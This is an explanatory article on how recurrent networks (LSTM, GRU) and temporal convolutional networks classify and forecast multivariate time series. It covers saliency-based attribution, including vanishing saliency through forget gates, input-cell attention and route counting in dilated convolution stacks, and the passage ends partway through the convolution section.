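# Explaining recurrent and temporal convolutional networks for multivariate time series classification and forecasting

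## What recurrent and temporal convolutional networks do with a time series

A multivariate time series records the values of several quantities at each time step. Recurrent neural networks and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) learn from examples to turn such a series into a class label or a forecast. Explanation methods try to identify which measurements a trained network's output depended on, since the output itself does not show this. How well they succeed depends a good deal on how information from early measurements reaches the output.

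For a patient's first two days in intensive care, hospital software arranges heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, glucose and other readings in an hourly table x. With T = 48 time steps and N = 17 variables, the table has 816 entries. Each entry x(i,t), called an *input cell*, is the value of variable i at time t, and x(t) is all N values at time t. A classifier turns the whole table into one number, such as the probability that the patient dies in hospital.

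A forecaster returns future values instead. From several days of pressure, humidity, wind and temperature, it might compute the temperature at each of the next 24 hours. The *horizon* is how far ahead a forecast step lies, and the *lag* is how far back an input lies. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) describes the main ways of forecasting at several horizons. A recursive forecaster predicts one step, uses that prediction as input for the next and repeats, so its errors accumulate. A direct forecaster computes the values at every horizon from the observed table. The choice matters for explanation because, in a recursive forecast, this morning's pressure influences the forecast for hour 24 partly through the 23 forecasts before it.

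Some inputs, such as calendars and scheduled events, are also known beyond the last observation. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the task as estimating the distribution of the targets' future values given their own past, the past of other variables, and any series whose future values are already known.

### Recurrent networks: the LSTM and the GRU

A recurrent network processes the table one time step at a time and passes a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden state h(t), from each step to the next. In the simplest version, h(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b), where training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b. These networks are hard to train over long stretches because the training signal tends to fade or explode as it passes back through many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory (LSTM), introduced in 1997, added a second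 list, the memory c(t), which changes mainly by addition. Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000.

In the equations below, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate i(t) is unrelated to the index i that numbers the variables; both notations are standard.

| Part | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
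| Forget gate | f(t) = σ(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f) | sets the share of the old memory that survives |
| Input gate | i(t) = σ(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t−1) + b_i) | sets the share of the new content that enters |
| Candidate | g(t) = tanh(W_g x(t) + U_g h(t−1) + b_g) | proposes new content, between −1 and 1 |
| Memory | c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t) | combines old and new |
| Output gate | o(t) = σ(W_o x(t) + U_o h(t−1) + b_o) | sets the share of the memory that shows |
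| Hidden state | h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)) | goes to the output and to the next step |

Suppose one entry of the memory holds 1.0. With a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.4, the new memory is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.7. With an output gate of 0.8, the hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(0.7), or about 0.48.

A classifier usually computes its answer from the last hidden state alone, as σ(v·h(T) + b), where v is a learned list of weights. A direct forecaster replaces v with a matrix that has one row per horizon. Anything the first 47 hours contribute must therefore pass through h and c. The first operation already mixes all 17 variables in weighted sums, so no part of the network has to hold the heart rate separately. The gates also depend on the input, so a blood-pressure reading at hour 30 can erase what the memory held from hour 5 while adding little content of its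 own.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) of Cho and colleagues (2014) drops the separate memory and uses a reset gate r(t) = σ(W_r x(t) + U_r h(t−1) + b_r) and an update gate z(t) = σ(W_z x(t) + U_z h(t−1) + b_z). It computes a candidate state m(t) = tanh(W_m x(t) + U_m (r(t) ⊙ h(t−1)) + b_m) and blends it with the old state to get h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ m(t).

### Temporal convolutional networks

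A TCN slides short filters along the time axis, stacks several layers of them, and computes the output from the top layer. Unlike a recurrent network, it carries no state from step to step. The generic form that most later work cites comes from Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*. They point out that the basic design, before the additions described below, is nearly the same as the time delay neural network that Waibel and colleagues proposed in 1989.

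The filters are *causal*: the output at time s depends only on inputs at time s and earlier. They are usually also *dilated*, which means that the inputs they combine lie d steps apart. For a single series and a filter w of size k,

F(s) = w(0) x(s) + w(1) x(s − d) + … + w(k−1) x(s − (k−1)d).

With kernel size k = 3 and dilation d = 4, the output at hour 40 combines hours 40, 36 and 32. The filter has a separate weight for each of the N variables at each of these hours and sums the weighted values, so an ordinary TCN mixes the variables in its first layer, as an LSTM does. Zeros added before the start of the series replace the missing past and keep every layer's output at length T.

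Without dilation, a filter of size 3 extends the reach by two steps per layer, so covering 48 hours would take 24 layers. Bai and colleagues double the dilation at each level, so the reach grows exponentially with depth.

Each level of Bai and colleagues' network is a residual block, which computes ReLU(x + 𝓕(x)). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and 𝓕 consists of two dilated causal convolutions, each followed by its own ReLU and by dropout, which blanks out whole channels at random during training. If the input and output differ in width, a convolution of size one adjusts the input before the addition. The block therefore learns a correction to its input, while the input itself bypasses the two dilated convolutions. Bai and colleagues found that this residual design stabilised training and improved the final results in all three tasks where they tested it.

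The *receptive field* is the span of time steps that can influence one output. For L levels with dilations d₁ to d_L and q convolutions per level it is

R = 1 + q (k − 1)(d₁ + … + d_L).

For filter size 3 and dilations 1, 2 and 4, a TCN with one convolution per level has a receptive field of 1 + 2 × 7 = 15 steps. With the usual two convolutions per level, the receptive field is 1 + 2 × 2 × 7 = 29 steps. Diagrams of TCNs tend to draw a single convolution per level, so it is easy to miscalculate the receptive field.

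In the intensive-care example, a network with a receptive field of 29 steps that computes its output at hour 48 depends only on hours 20 to 48. Hours 1 to 19 have exactly zero influence, so any explanation that assigns them importance is wrong. Adding a fourth level with dilation 8 extends the receptive field to 61 steps, which covers the whole stay. A classifier that averages the top layer over all time steps is also not limited to the last 29 hours. Influence is uneven within the receptive field because more paths through the filters lead to some lags than to others.

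An LSTM has no such fixed limit and can in principle retain information from the first hour indefinitely. At run time it needs only its current state and the next row of measurements, while a TCN needs the raw series as far back as its receptive field extends. But a TCN can process all time steps in parallel during training, whereas an LSTM has to process them one at a time.

### How they became the default

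Recurrent networks and TCNs both accept series of any length, because a recurrent network can take more steps and a TCN can slide its filters further. This makes them useful for hospital stays, machine runs and sales histories, which rarely have the same length.

They also spare the analyst much of the work of designing features. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, credit recurrent and convolutional models with higher accuracy and with removing the heavy pre-processing that earlier methods required. In a clinical benchmark, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019) used data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death. Their logistic regression needed 714 hand-made features: six summary statistics over seven sub-periods for each of 17 variables. Their LSTMs took the hourly table as input and performed better.

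DeepAR, a forecasting model developed at Amazon, trained one recurrent network on many related series. At each step the network produced a probability distribution, and a value drawn from it was fed back in as input to the next step. Repeating this process gave a range of possible futures. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 series, with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and an LSTM. The M4 series were univariate, so his win provides no evidence about combining variables. Saidd cites two surveys that describe LSTMs as the default neural baseline for forecasting from 2017 to 2021.

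The case for convolution rests largely on experiments by Bai and colleagues. They used one TCN design for every task, varying only the depth and occasionally the filter size. They compared it with an LSTM, a GRU and a plain recurrent network, which had roughly the same number of parameters and settings chosen by grid search. Researchers had long used the same tasks to compare recurrent networks with each other.

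In one of these, the network receives the image of a handwritten digit as a sequence of 784 pixels, one at a time, and must identify the digit. The TCN classified 99.0% of the images correctly, the GRU 96.2% and the LSTM 87.2%. In the copy-memory task, the network receives ten random digits, then a long run of zeros, and must reproduce the ten digits at the end. The TCN reached 100% accuracy at every length tested. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the gap reached 50 steps, and the GRU's before it reached 200. The LSTM did better than the TCN at predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a fairly small collection of English text, with a perplexity of 78.9 against 88.7 (lower is better).

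The copy-memory result is striking, but it partly follows from the TCN's configuration. For the version with a gap of 1,000 steps, Bai and colleagues gave the TCN eight levels and filters of size 8, which gives a receptive field of 3,571 steps by the formula above. The receptive field therefore covered the digits before training began, whereas the LSTM had to learn to retain them. Choosing a sufficient depth is harder without knowing in advance how far back the useful information lies. With filters of size 3 or less, the TCN also did no better than guessing on this task.

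These tasks were also limited to synthetic tests, music and language, and none used a series of physical or clinical measurements. The music comes closest, with 88 on-or-off variables per step, one for each piano key. The TCN did better there too, by a small margin on Bach's chorales (a loss of 8.10 against 8.45 for the LSTM). The study is therefore good evidence that long memory doesn't require recurrence, but weak evidence about which family to choose for measurements such as blood tests.

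### Where the two families stand in 2025 and 2026

Recurrent and temporal convolutional networks now have strong competitors. Transformers compare positions in the series directly through attention, a learned weighting, without passing a state from step to step. The widely used PatchTST first cuts each series into short patches. Linear forecasters are far simpler. DLinear splits a series into a trend and a seasonal part and applies one linear layer to each. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues showed that it matched or beat the transformers of the day on standard benchmarks.

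Saidd compared nine architectures on hourly prices of 12 assets, a mix of currencies, cryptocurrencies and share indices. Each asset had five input variables, and the forecast horizons were 4 and 24 hours. ModernTCN, a convolutional design with large filters that work on each channel separately, had the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon. PatchTST came second by average rank, DLinear fifth and the LSTM last.

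The LSTM's last place should count for little. Its error on cryptocurrencies was 7.6 times the best model's, which Saidd attributes to training that failed to converge, and each architecture had only five tuning trials per asset class and horizon. On the euro–dollar rate four hours ahead, the LSTM's error was within 18% of the best model's. Across the benchmark, the forecasts got the direction of the price right 50.08% of the time, no better than chance, so even the ranking of the top models reflects the size of their errors more than an ability to predict which way prices will move.

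The plain TCN is now used mostly as a baseline. For example, *Patch-Level Tokenization with CNN Encoders and Attention for Improved Transformer Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) uses it as one of two baselines and describes it as a common choice.

Recurrence has had more of a revival through *pretrained* forecasters, which are trained once on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Most are transformers, but TiRex (Auer et al., 2025) is a recurrent model with 35 million parameters. It uses the sLSTM, an LSTM variant that replaces the sigmoid of the classical gates with an exponential, which removes their ceiling of 1 (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026). *TempoPFN* (2025) also compresses the whole past into one hidden state, although that survey, which appeared later, calls TiRex the only recurrent model of its kind.

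TiRex-2, the successor by Podest and colleagues, extends the approach to many variables. It runs a recurrent network over time on each variable separately and lets the variables exchange information through attention at each patch of 32 time steps. Removing the attention lowered the model's score by 9.7 points from 45.5 on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. A score of 45.5 means that the forecast error was, on a geometric average over tasks, 45.5% lower than that of repeating the last season.

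In October 2026, *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) compared several pretrained models on fev-bench. TiRex scored 42.6 points and TiRex-2 scored 45.5. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3, both transformers, scored 47.3 and 49.0, and Mistral AI's transformer, Timestral, scored highest with 50.4. A month later, *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) introduced ci-proto, a recurrent model whose largest version, with 167 million parameters, scored higher than all of these models on the same benchmark.

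Its recurrence, unlike the LSTM's, is linear in the previous state. The update is roughly h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t), where A(t) and B(t) can depend on the current input but not on h(t−1). In an LSTM the gates also depend on h(t−1), so each step can't be computed until the previous one is finished. Linear updates can be combined in advance, so the hardware can work on many steps at once. An explanation method written for LSTM gates needs changes to work with this design.

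The newer models also show that a model can process a long series accurately without remembering its distant past. Podest and colleagues fed TiRex-2 a stream of 32 million steps and found no loss of accuracy. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* tested recall on household electricity use measured every minute. The models had to forecast the effect of a scheduled power cut from a single earlier one. After extra training on long series, ci-proto forecast the effect almost exactly when the earlier cut was 2 million steps back, or nearly four years. TiRex-2 managed this only when the earlier cut was no more than a few thousand steps back. The two TiRex-2 results are compatible because the 32-million-step stream came from a simple process in which the distant past hardly matters.

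Leaderboards of this kind deserve some caution. *Foundation or Formula?*, a comparison of TimesFM-3 with classical models (2026), cites a finding that of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters, only about 6% appeared in none of the models' training data. The TiRex-2 and ci-proto teams reduced this problem by filtering their training data for overlap with fev-bench. These benchmarks also score only forecasts, so they don't show whether an LSTM or a TCN is a sensible classifier for one hospital's records.

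### What counts as an explanation

The most common explanation for either family is an *attribution map*, a T by N table that scores how much each input cell mattered to one output of the model. The map for the patient above has 816 scores, all for a single predicted probability. A 24-hour temperature forecast has 24 outputs and therefore 24 maps, which may differ. The simplest score is *saliency*, the size of the gradient |∂y/∂x(i,t)|, which measures how strongly the output y responds to a very small change in that one cell.

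A map for one patient is a *local* explanation. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population, for instance through the average score of each variable across all patients. Averaging patients' maps at each time step is riskier. If one patient deteriorates at hour 10 and another at hour 40, the averaged map shows weak scores at both hours and describes neither patient accurately.

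Many methods go beyond small changes and compare the model's output with and without a measurement. A network has no built-in way to leave a measurement out, so the analyst has to choose a *baseline*, a reference value that stands for absence. Zero is a common choice, but it doesn't always represent absence. In raw units, a heart rate of zero means cardiac arrest. If the analyst has rescaled each variable to have mean zero, zero means an average heart rate, which is itself informative in a very sick patient. Replacing values can also produce an *off-distribution input*, a series unlike any in the training data, for which the model's output may mean little.

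*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. It is separate from whether people find the explanation convincing. Suppose a network predicts death mainly from how often staff ordered a certain blood test. A faithful map would highlight the test, though a doctor might well reject it. A map that highlighted falling blood pressure would seem medically sound but misdescribe the model.

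People can easily spot crude errors in an explanation map for a photograph, such as one that marks the lawn instead of the dog. Rojat and colleagues observe that people have no comparable intuition for a signal drawn as a curve, and they suspect that judging explanations by eye is therefore less useful for time series. Expertise only partly makes up for this, because the important feature may be a slope, a rhythm or the delay between two variables, and none of these fills a set of input cells the way a dog fills a set of pixels. Two variables may also carry nearly the same information, as systolic and mean blood pressure do, so a map that marks either one looks equally reasonable, whichever the network relied on. Researchers therefore have to test maps by other means, such as planting a known signal in artificial data and checking whether the map marks it.

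## Why gradients fade through recurrent memory

In an LSTM, the effect of a small change to an input value has to pass through every later time step, and each step can weaken it, so an early measurement may have low saliency simply because it is early. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues named this effect *vanishing saliency* in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), and concluded that saliency can't reliably find important inputs at arbitrary times in a recurrent network. How much saliency fades depends on the trained network, and a faded score isn't always wrong.

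### The gradient through both parts of the state

Let y = v·h(T) + b be the classifier's output before the final logistic function. A small change in x(i,t) alters the gates and the candidate at step t, which changes both the memory c(t) and the hidden state h(t). The change in c(t) carries over to c(t+1) through the forget gate. The change in h(t) affects the gates and the candidate at step t+1 through the matrices U. A correct derivative of y with respect to x(i,t) must therefore track the changes in c and h together.

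Write q(t) = o(t) ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c(t))) for the *output factor*, which measures how strongly the hidden state responds to the memory at the same step. The one-step derivatives are then:

| From | To | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| c(t−1) | c(t) | f(t) |
| c(t−1) | h(t) | q(t) ⊙ f(t) |
| h(t−1) | c(t) | a sum of terms, each containing U_f, U_i or U_g |
| h(t−1) | h(t) | the same sum times q(t), plus a term containing U_o |

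The full gradient adds up every route from step t to step T. The most direct route stays in the memory all the way and leaves it once, at the end. If j numbers the entries of the memory, this route contributes

Σ_j v_j · q_j(T) · f_j(T) · f_j(T−1) · … · f_j(t+1) · ∂c_j(t)/∂x(i,t).

Only the product of forget gates gains factors as the measurement lies further back. If every forget gate along the way equals 0.9, the effect halves about every 7 steps, and about 0.5% of it survives 50 steps. If every gate equals 0.99, the effect halves about every 69 steps, and about 61% survives. A small difference in the gates therefore makes a very large difference to the map. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) gives the rule that a memory lasting about K steps needs a forget gate near 1 − 1/K. For 50 steps, that is 0.98, which leaves 36% of the effect.

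The routes through the hidden state are harder to summarise because they multiply weight matrices as well as gates. *h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) splits the LSTM's gradient into a part that flows through the memory and a part that flows through everything else. It does this for the gradient with respect to the weights, but the step from one state to the next is the same. The second part can swamp the first when the recurrent weights are large, and dies out when they are small, leaving the direct route through the memory. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites two later analyses, by Can and colleagues and by Ohno and Kumagai, in which the forget gate dominates the network's time scale under fairly general conditions.

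Gradients fade in a similar way in other recurrent designs. The GRU's direct route multiplies the gradient by 1 − z(t) at each step, with no output factor, because the hidden state is also the memory. Some newer forecasters use layers whose recurrence is linear in the previous state, so the gradient's only route is through the product of the matrices A(t). *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) finds exponential fading in these layers too, and reduces it by fixing one channel's decay factor at one.

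Ismail and colleagues derived the fading of the LSTM's gradient differently and overstated it. They chained the gradient through the hidden state h alone, as a product of terms ∂h(s)/∂h(s−1). After dropping the terms that contain weight matrices, they had a factor of q(s) ⊙ f(s) for every step. But f(s) is the derivative with respect to the old memory c(s−1), not the old hidden state h(s−1). Converting it to a derivative with respect to h(s−1) requires dividing by q(s−1), and these divisions cancel every output factor q except the last.

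In the earlier LSTM example, the memory entry has a value of 0.7 and an output gate of 0.8, which gives an output factor of 0.51. If the entry stays at that value for 50 steps with a forget gate of 0.99, the direct route keeps 0.51 × 0.61, or about 31%, of the original effect on the memory. If the output factor were repeated at every step, less than a quadrillionth would remain. The forget gates still control how much saliency survives, as the paper claims, but its formula can't show that saliency must vanish. The support for that claim comes from the paper's experiments.

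### Input-cell attention

Ismail and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which gives early inputs a route to the output that bypasses the memory. Their *input-cell attention* changes what the LSTM receives at each step:

1. At step t, the network collects all the measurements so far, x(1) to x(t), as the rows of a matrix X_t.
2. It computes weights A_t = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁ X_tᵀ)), where training sets W₁ and W₂. A_t has r rows, and the softmax makes the weights in each row positive and sum to one over the t time steps.
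3. It forms M_t = A_t X_t. Each row of M_t is a weighted average of the past measurements.
4. It averages the r rows into one list of N values, the version used in the experiments, or strings them together into a longer list.
5. The LSTM takes this list in place of x(t), and its gates otherwise work as before.

At the last step, the first hour's measurements enter the gates directly, scaled by an attention weight. If the weights are spread evenly over 100 steps, each step gets a weight of 1%, regardless of age. Along the direct path through a memory with forget gates of 0.9, only about 0.003% of the first step's contribution would remain.

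This changes the model, so it can't explain an LSTM that is already in use. It also takes more computation, since every step uses all past measurements. The weights depend on the content of each past measurement but not on its position, so the LSTM still has to record some of the order.

### The box experiments

To test saliency against a known answer, Ismail and colleagues built two-class datasets of 100 time steps by 100 variables. They filled every input cell with random noise of mean zero and variance one. They then added 1 to a box of important cells for the positive class and subtracted 1 from it for the negative class, so only those cells distinguished the classes. The box lay in roughly the first 30 steps ("early"), the middle 40 or the last 30 ("late").

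They measured how much each map R overlaps with the absolute input values |x| using the weighted Jaccard similarity, Σ min(|x|, R) / Σ max(|x|, R), where both sums run over all input cells. Each table entry gives the overlap and then the classification accuracy.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000; 53.4% | 0.000; 98.6% | 0.019; 100% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000; 50.7% | 0.000; 53.2% | 0.013; 100% |
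| LSTM, max pooling | 0.002; 99.9% | 0.001; 100% | 0.002; 100% |
| LSTM, mean pooling | 0.007; 99.9% | 0.038; 100% | 0.033; 99.9% |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.048; 100% | 0.048; 100% | 0.045; 100% |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 0.103; 100% | 0.124; 100% | 0.110; 100% |

The pooling networks take the maximum or the mean of the hidden states over all steps, and self-attention takes a learned weighted average of them. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that processes the series backwards. The gradients at the early box still faded, even though the backward network reaches that box last. This is probably because the classifier used the output at the final time step, where the backward network has processed only one row of measurements.

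The overlap scores understate how well the maps match the box, because the formula compares each map with noisy input values instead of the box itself. If the middle box covers 40 variables, even a perfect map, with 1 in every cell of the box and 0 everywhere else, would score only about 0.14. Input-cell attention's 0.124 is close to that.

The plain LSTM's result on the early box is weak evidence against saliency, because the network had hardly learned to use the box. Its accuracy was 53.4%, with 50% expected from guessing, and a faithful saliency map should not mark a box that the network ignores. The same applies to three further datasets, with boxes in mixed or multiple positions, where the plain LSTM scored between 49% and 52%.

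This failure came more from training than from a limit of the architecture. The LSTM also did badly on Bai and colleagues' copy-memory task, but Kanuparthi and colleagues trained plain LSTMs on a similar task, using 100,000 sequences for up to 600 passes. Most runs reached about 100% accuracy with a delay of 100 steps, and the best run reached about 82% with a delay of 300.

The initial values of the gates may affect how quickly gradients fade. With biases near zero, forget gates start around 0.5, so the gradient along the direct route roughly halves at every step. Tallec and Ollivier's *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (2018) recommends setting the initial biases to match the expected length of the dependencies. For dependencies of about K steps, a forget-gate bias of log(K − 1) gives a gate value of 1 − 1/K when the gate's other inputs are zero.

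The middle box is much better evidence. The plain LSTM was 98.6% accurate there, which it could achieve only by using the box, yet the overlap was 0.000. Ismail and colleagues' example map for this dataset shows no visible importance except in the last few steps, which contain only noise. Max pooling gives a similar result on the early box, with 99.9% accuracy and an overlap of 0.002.

One weakness of the overlap score is that it depends on the overall size of the gradients. A map with small values everywhere scores near zero even if its largest values are in the right place, and the paper mentions no rescaling. The paper's other measure helps a little. It adds up the absolute differences from an ideal map of ones and zeros and divides by the number of cells in the box, so an empty map scores 1. The plain LSTM scored 1.003 on the middle box. Provided that no single saliency value exceeds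 1, this means that more of the total saliency lay outside the box than inside it, though not how much more.

A direct route to the early inputs doesn't guarantee a good map either. When Ismail and colleagues combined input-cell attention with self-attention, the map's overlap with the early box was 0.124, but its overlap with the middle and late boxes was 0.014, even though accuracy was near 100% for all three. On the mixed-position data, input-cell attention alone produced the best map but only 77.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for self-attention.

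### The brain-imaging study

Ismail and colleagues then used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, with 566 people for training and 183 for testing. Each series recorded activity in 360 brain regions over 38 steps of a task followed by 10 steps of rest. The network had to tell whether the task was gambling or a memory task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so importance assigned to those last 10 steps is suspect.

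More than 70% of the input cells in the top 10% of the plain LSTM's map came from the rest period. Removing that top 10% lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the top 10% of cells in the input-cell attention network's map lowered that network's accuracy by 9.5%.

The 2% and 9.5% figures come from different networks, so the contrast between them is less informative than it seems. The second network may rely more heavily on a few inputs. To avoid this problem, Ismail and colleagues also removed the cells ranked highest by the attention network's map and tested the plain LSTM on the result. Its accuracy fell by 6%, so it depended more on those cells than on the ones its own map ranked highest. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the LSTM's own map was misleading, although removing inputs can also disturb a network by producing an off-distribution series.

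### Forgetting, saturation and misleading maps

A low score for an early measurement can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

The forget gates may have erased the measurement from the network's memory. In that case, changing the measurement would not alter the output, and a score near zero is correct. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026), which explains anomalies that a GRU detects in networks of connections, relies on this. It ranks past snapshots by the size of the gradient and treats small gradients for snapshots that the gates suppressed as faithful to the model. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) likewise scores a piece of evidence partly by how much of it later steps have erased.

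The gradient may instead be small because tanh has *saturated*. The function is nearly flat for large inputs. At a memory entry of c = 3.0 its slope is only 0.01, so a tiny change to the evidence behind that entry has almost no effect. But if that evidence supplied 2.5 of the 3.0, removing it would cut tanh(c) from 0.995 to 0.46. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports saturation in an LSTM that predicts the next word of a text, where the plain gradient gave a counterintuitive, slightly negative score. If only the output saturates, the scores at all time steps shrink by the same factor and keep their order.

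A map can also be misleading when the network retains the essential information and no activation function is flat. One example is a memory without tanh, where the middle box covers steps 31 to 70 and 40 variables. At each step the network adds the average of those 40 variables to a memory with a forget gate of 0.95, and the sign of the memory at step 100 gives the class. The box contributes either +3.74 or −3.74 to the final memory, while the noise from all 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.51, so the network is almost never wrong.

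Yet only 19% of the total gradient falls inside the box. The last step, which is pure noise, has a gradient nearly 5 times that of the box's last step and 34 times that of its first. These gradients are correct, since a unit change at step 100 would move the output more than a unit change at step 50, but they don't show which inputs produced the answer. The network got the answer right by adding up many small contributions, whereas a gradient measures sensitivity to each step separately, without accounting for the input's value at that step.

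Replacing measurements helps tell these cases apart. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) defines occlusion as the change in the output when an input is set to zero, whereas gradients simulate an infinitely small change. If an analyst replaces the whole early stretch and the output stays the same, the network probably no longer retains it. If the output changes a lot despite tiny gradients, saturation or an accumulation of small effects is more likely. Replacing one measurement at a time would miss the accumulation.

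### The case for even credit

Hochreiter, who introduced the LSTM with Schmidhuber, has long argued nearly the opposite of vanishing saliency. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019), a chapter he co-wrote, presents *uniform credit assignment* as the LSTM's central advantage. A memory cell with no input gate and a forget gate of one adds up what it receives, so an error at the end of the sequence reaches the cell's input at every time step with the same strength. The first word of a sentence can therefore count as much as the last, whereas ordinary recurrent networks give more credit to recent inputs.

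The chapter states that the argument requires forget gates at or close to one. The original LSTM of 1997 had no forget gate, so its direct route multiplied by exactly one. The chapter also shows that with smaller gates, the scores from relevance propagation, a method that divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network, also shrink with the product of the forget gates. It proposes LSTM variants that fix the gate at one.

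The two camps largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about how trained networks behave, which anyone with access to a network can check. The software computes every forget gate each time it processes a series, and multiplying the gates from hour 5 to hour 48 shows how much of the gradient survives along the direct route for that patient. The product can differ between patients and between entries of the same memory.

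Some trained LSTMs do use inputs from months earlier. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) predicted a river's daily flow from 365 days of weather, using an LSTM with only 10 memory entries. They scored the inputs with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the actual input, and counted how many past days had a noticeable influence. In a snowy river basin, the count was 140 to 150 days during the spring melt and at most 10 to 20 days in summer. In a basin without snow, it peaked at a median of about 120 days in the wet season.

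A reach of 145 days corresponds to a forget gate of about 0.993 by the 1 − 1/K rule. The seasonal pattern makes physical sense, since snow that falls in November reaches the river in April. However, Kratzert and colleagues chose the cut-off for "noticeable" by trial, and a map that looks plausible to a hydrologist isn't necessarily faithful to the network. Still, a network whose saliency always vanished after a few steps would not produce this result. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent ranking of LSTMs, transformers and linear forecasters by how strongly they favour recent inputs, though it used windows of only 24 steps.

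Training can also remove the bias without changing the architecture. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) showed this in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. During training, they repeatedly replaced the input cells that had the smallest gradients with random values, and penalised the network if its output probabilities changed. On three new box datasets, an ordinarily trained LSTM produced better saliency maps the later the box appeared. With the new training, the maps were equally good wherever the box was.

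This doesn't prove that the ordinary LSTM's maps were wrong, since the new training may have changed which inputs the network uses. The new training also didn't make the LSTM's saliency maps good in general. On ten other synthetic datasets, where the LSTMs classified at least 99% of the series correctly, the average precision of their saliency maps was lower than that of random scores, by 0.113 with ordinary training and 0.119 with the new training.

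## How stacked temporal filters spread importance over time

In a TCN, a measurement affects the output through the layers rather than through every later time step. With three levels and one convolution per level, it is multiplied by three filter weights on the way to the output, whether it is one hour old or fourteen. Bai and colleagues list this as an advantage of TCNs because gradients don't vanish or explode along the time axis. Gradients can still shrink from layer to layer in a deep stack, but this affects old and recent measurements about equally. A TCN spreads importance unevenly across lags for a different reason: the filters connect some lags to the output by more routes than others.

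### Counting the routes

Take a filter size of 3 and dilations of 1, 2 and 4, with one convolution per level. On its way down from the output, a route goes back 0, 4 or 8 steps at the top level, 0, 2 or 4 at the middle level and 0, 1 or 2 at the bottom. The lag is the sum of the three. Three routes lead to lag 4 (4+0+0, 0+4+0 and 0+2+2), but only one leads to lag 7 (4+2+1). In general, the number of routes to lag n is the coefficient of zⁿ in

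(1 + z + z²)(1 + z² + z⁴)(1 + z⁴ + z⁸).

| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter size 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter size 3, residual links | 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter size 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

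The first row adds up to 27 routes. If every filter weight had the same positive value w and the network had no nonlinearity, the gradient at each lag would be w³ times the number of routes at that lag. For an output at hour 48, hour 44 would then have three times the saliency of hour 41, whatever the patient's readings were.

With filter size 2, the steps back are 0 or 4, 0 or 2, and 0 or 1, so each lag from 0 to 7 has exactly one route, just as each number has one binary form. Larger filters also give one route per lag if the dilation grows by a factor equal to the filter size. For example, filters of size 3 with dilations 1, 3 and 9 reach each lag from 0 to 26 by one route. The uneven counts come from doubling the dilation while using filters wider than 2.

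Dilation still makes the profile much flatter. Covering the same 15 steps without dilation takes seven layers of size-3 filters, which give lag 7 393 routes and lags 0 and 14 only one each. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence in such stacks approaches a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows linearly with the number of layers, so the share of the field with much influence shrinks. Their networks processed images with symmetric filters, so the peak lay at the output's own position, whereas in a causal stack it lies halfway back through the receptive field.

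Residual links let a route skip a convolution without going back in time. In the second row of the table, one link bypasses each convolution, which raises the number of routes to lag 0 from 1 to 8 but leaves the number to lag 14 at 1. The average lag over all routes falls from 7 to 5.25. In Bai and colleagues' block, each link bypasses two convolutions, and the same filters and dilations give 1,000 routes. Of these, 8 lead to the newest measurement (lag 0), 75 to the one 14 hours earlier and 1 to the one 28 hours earlier.

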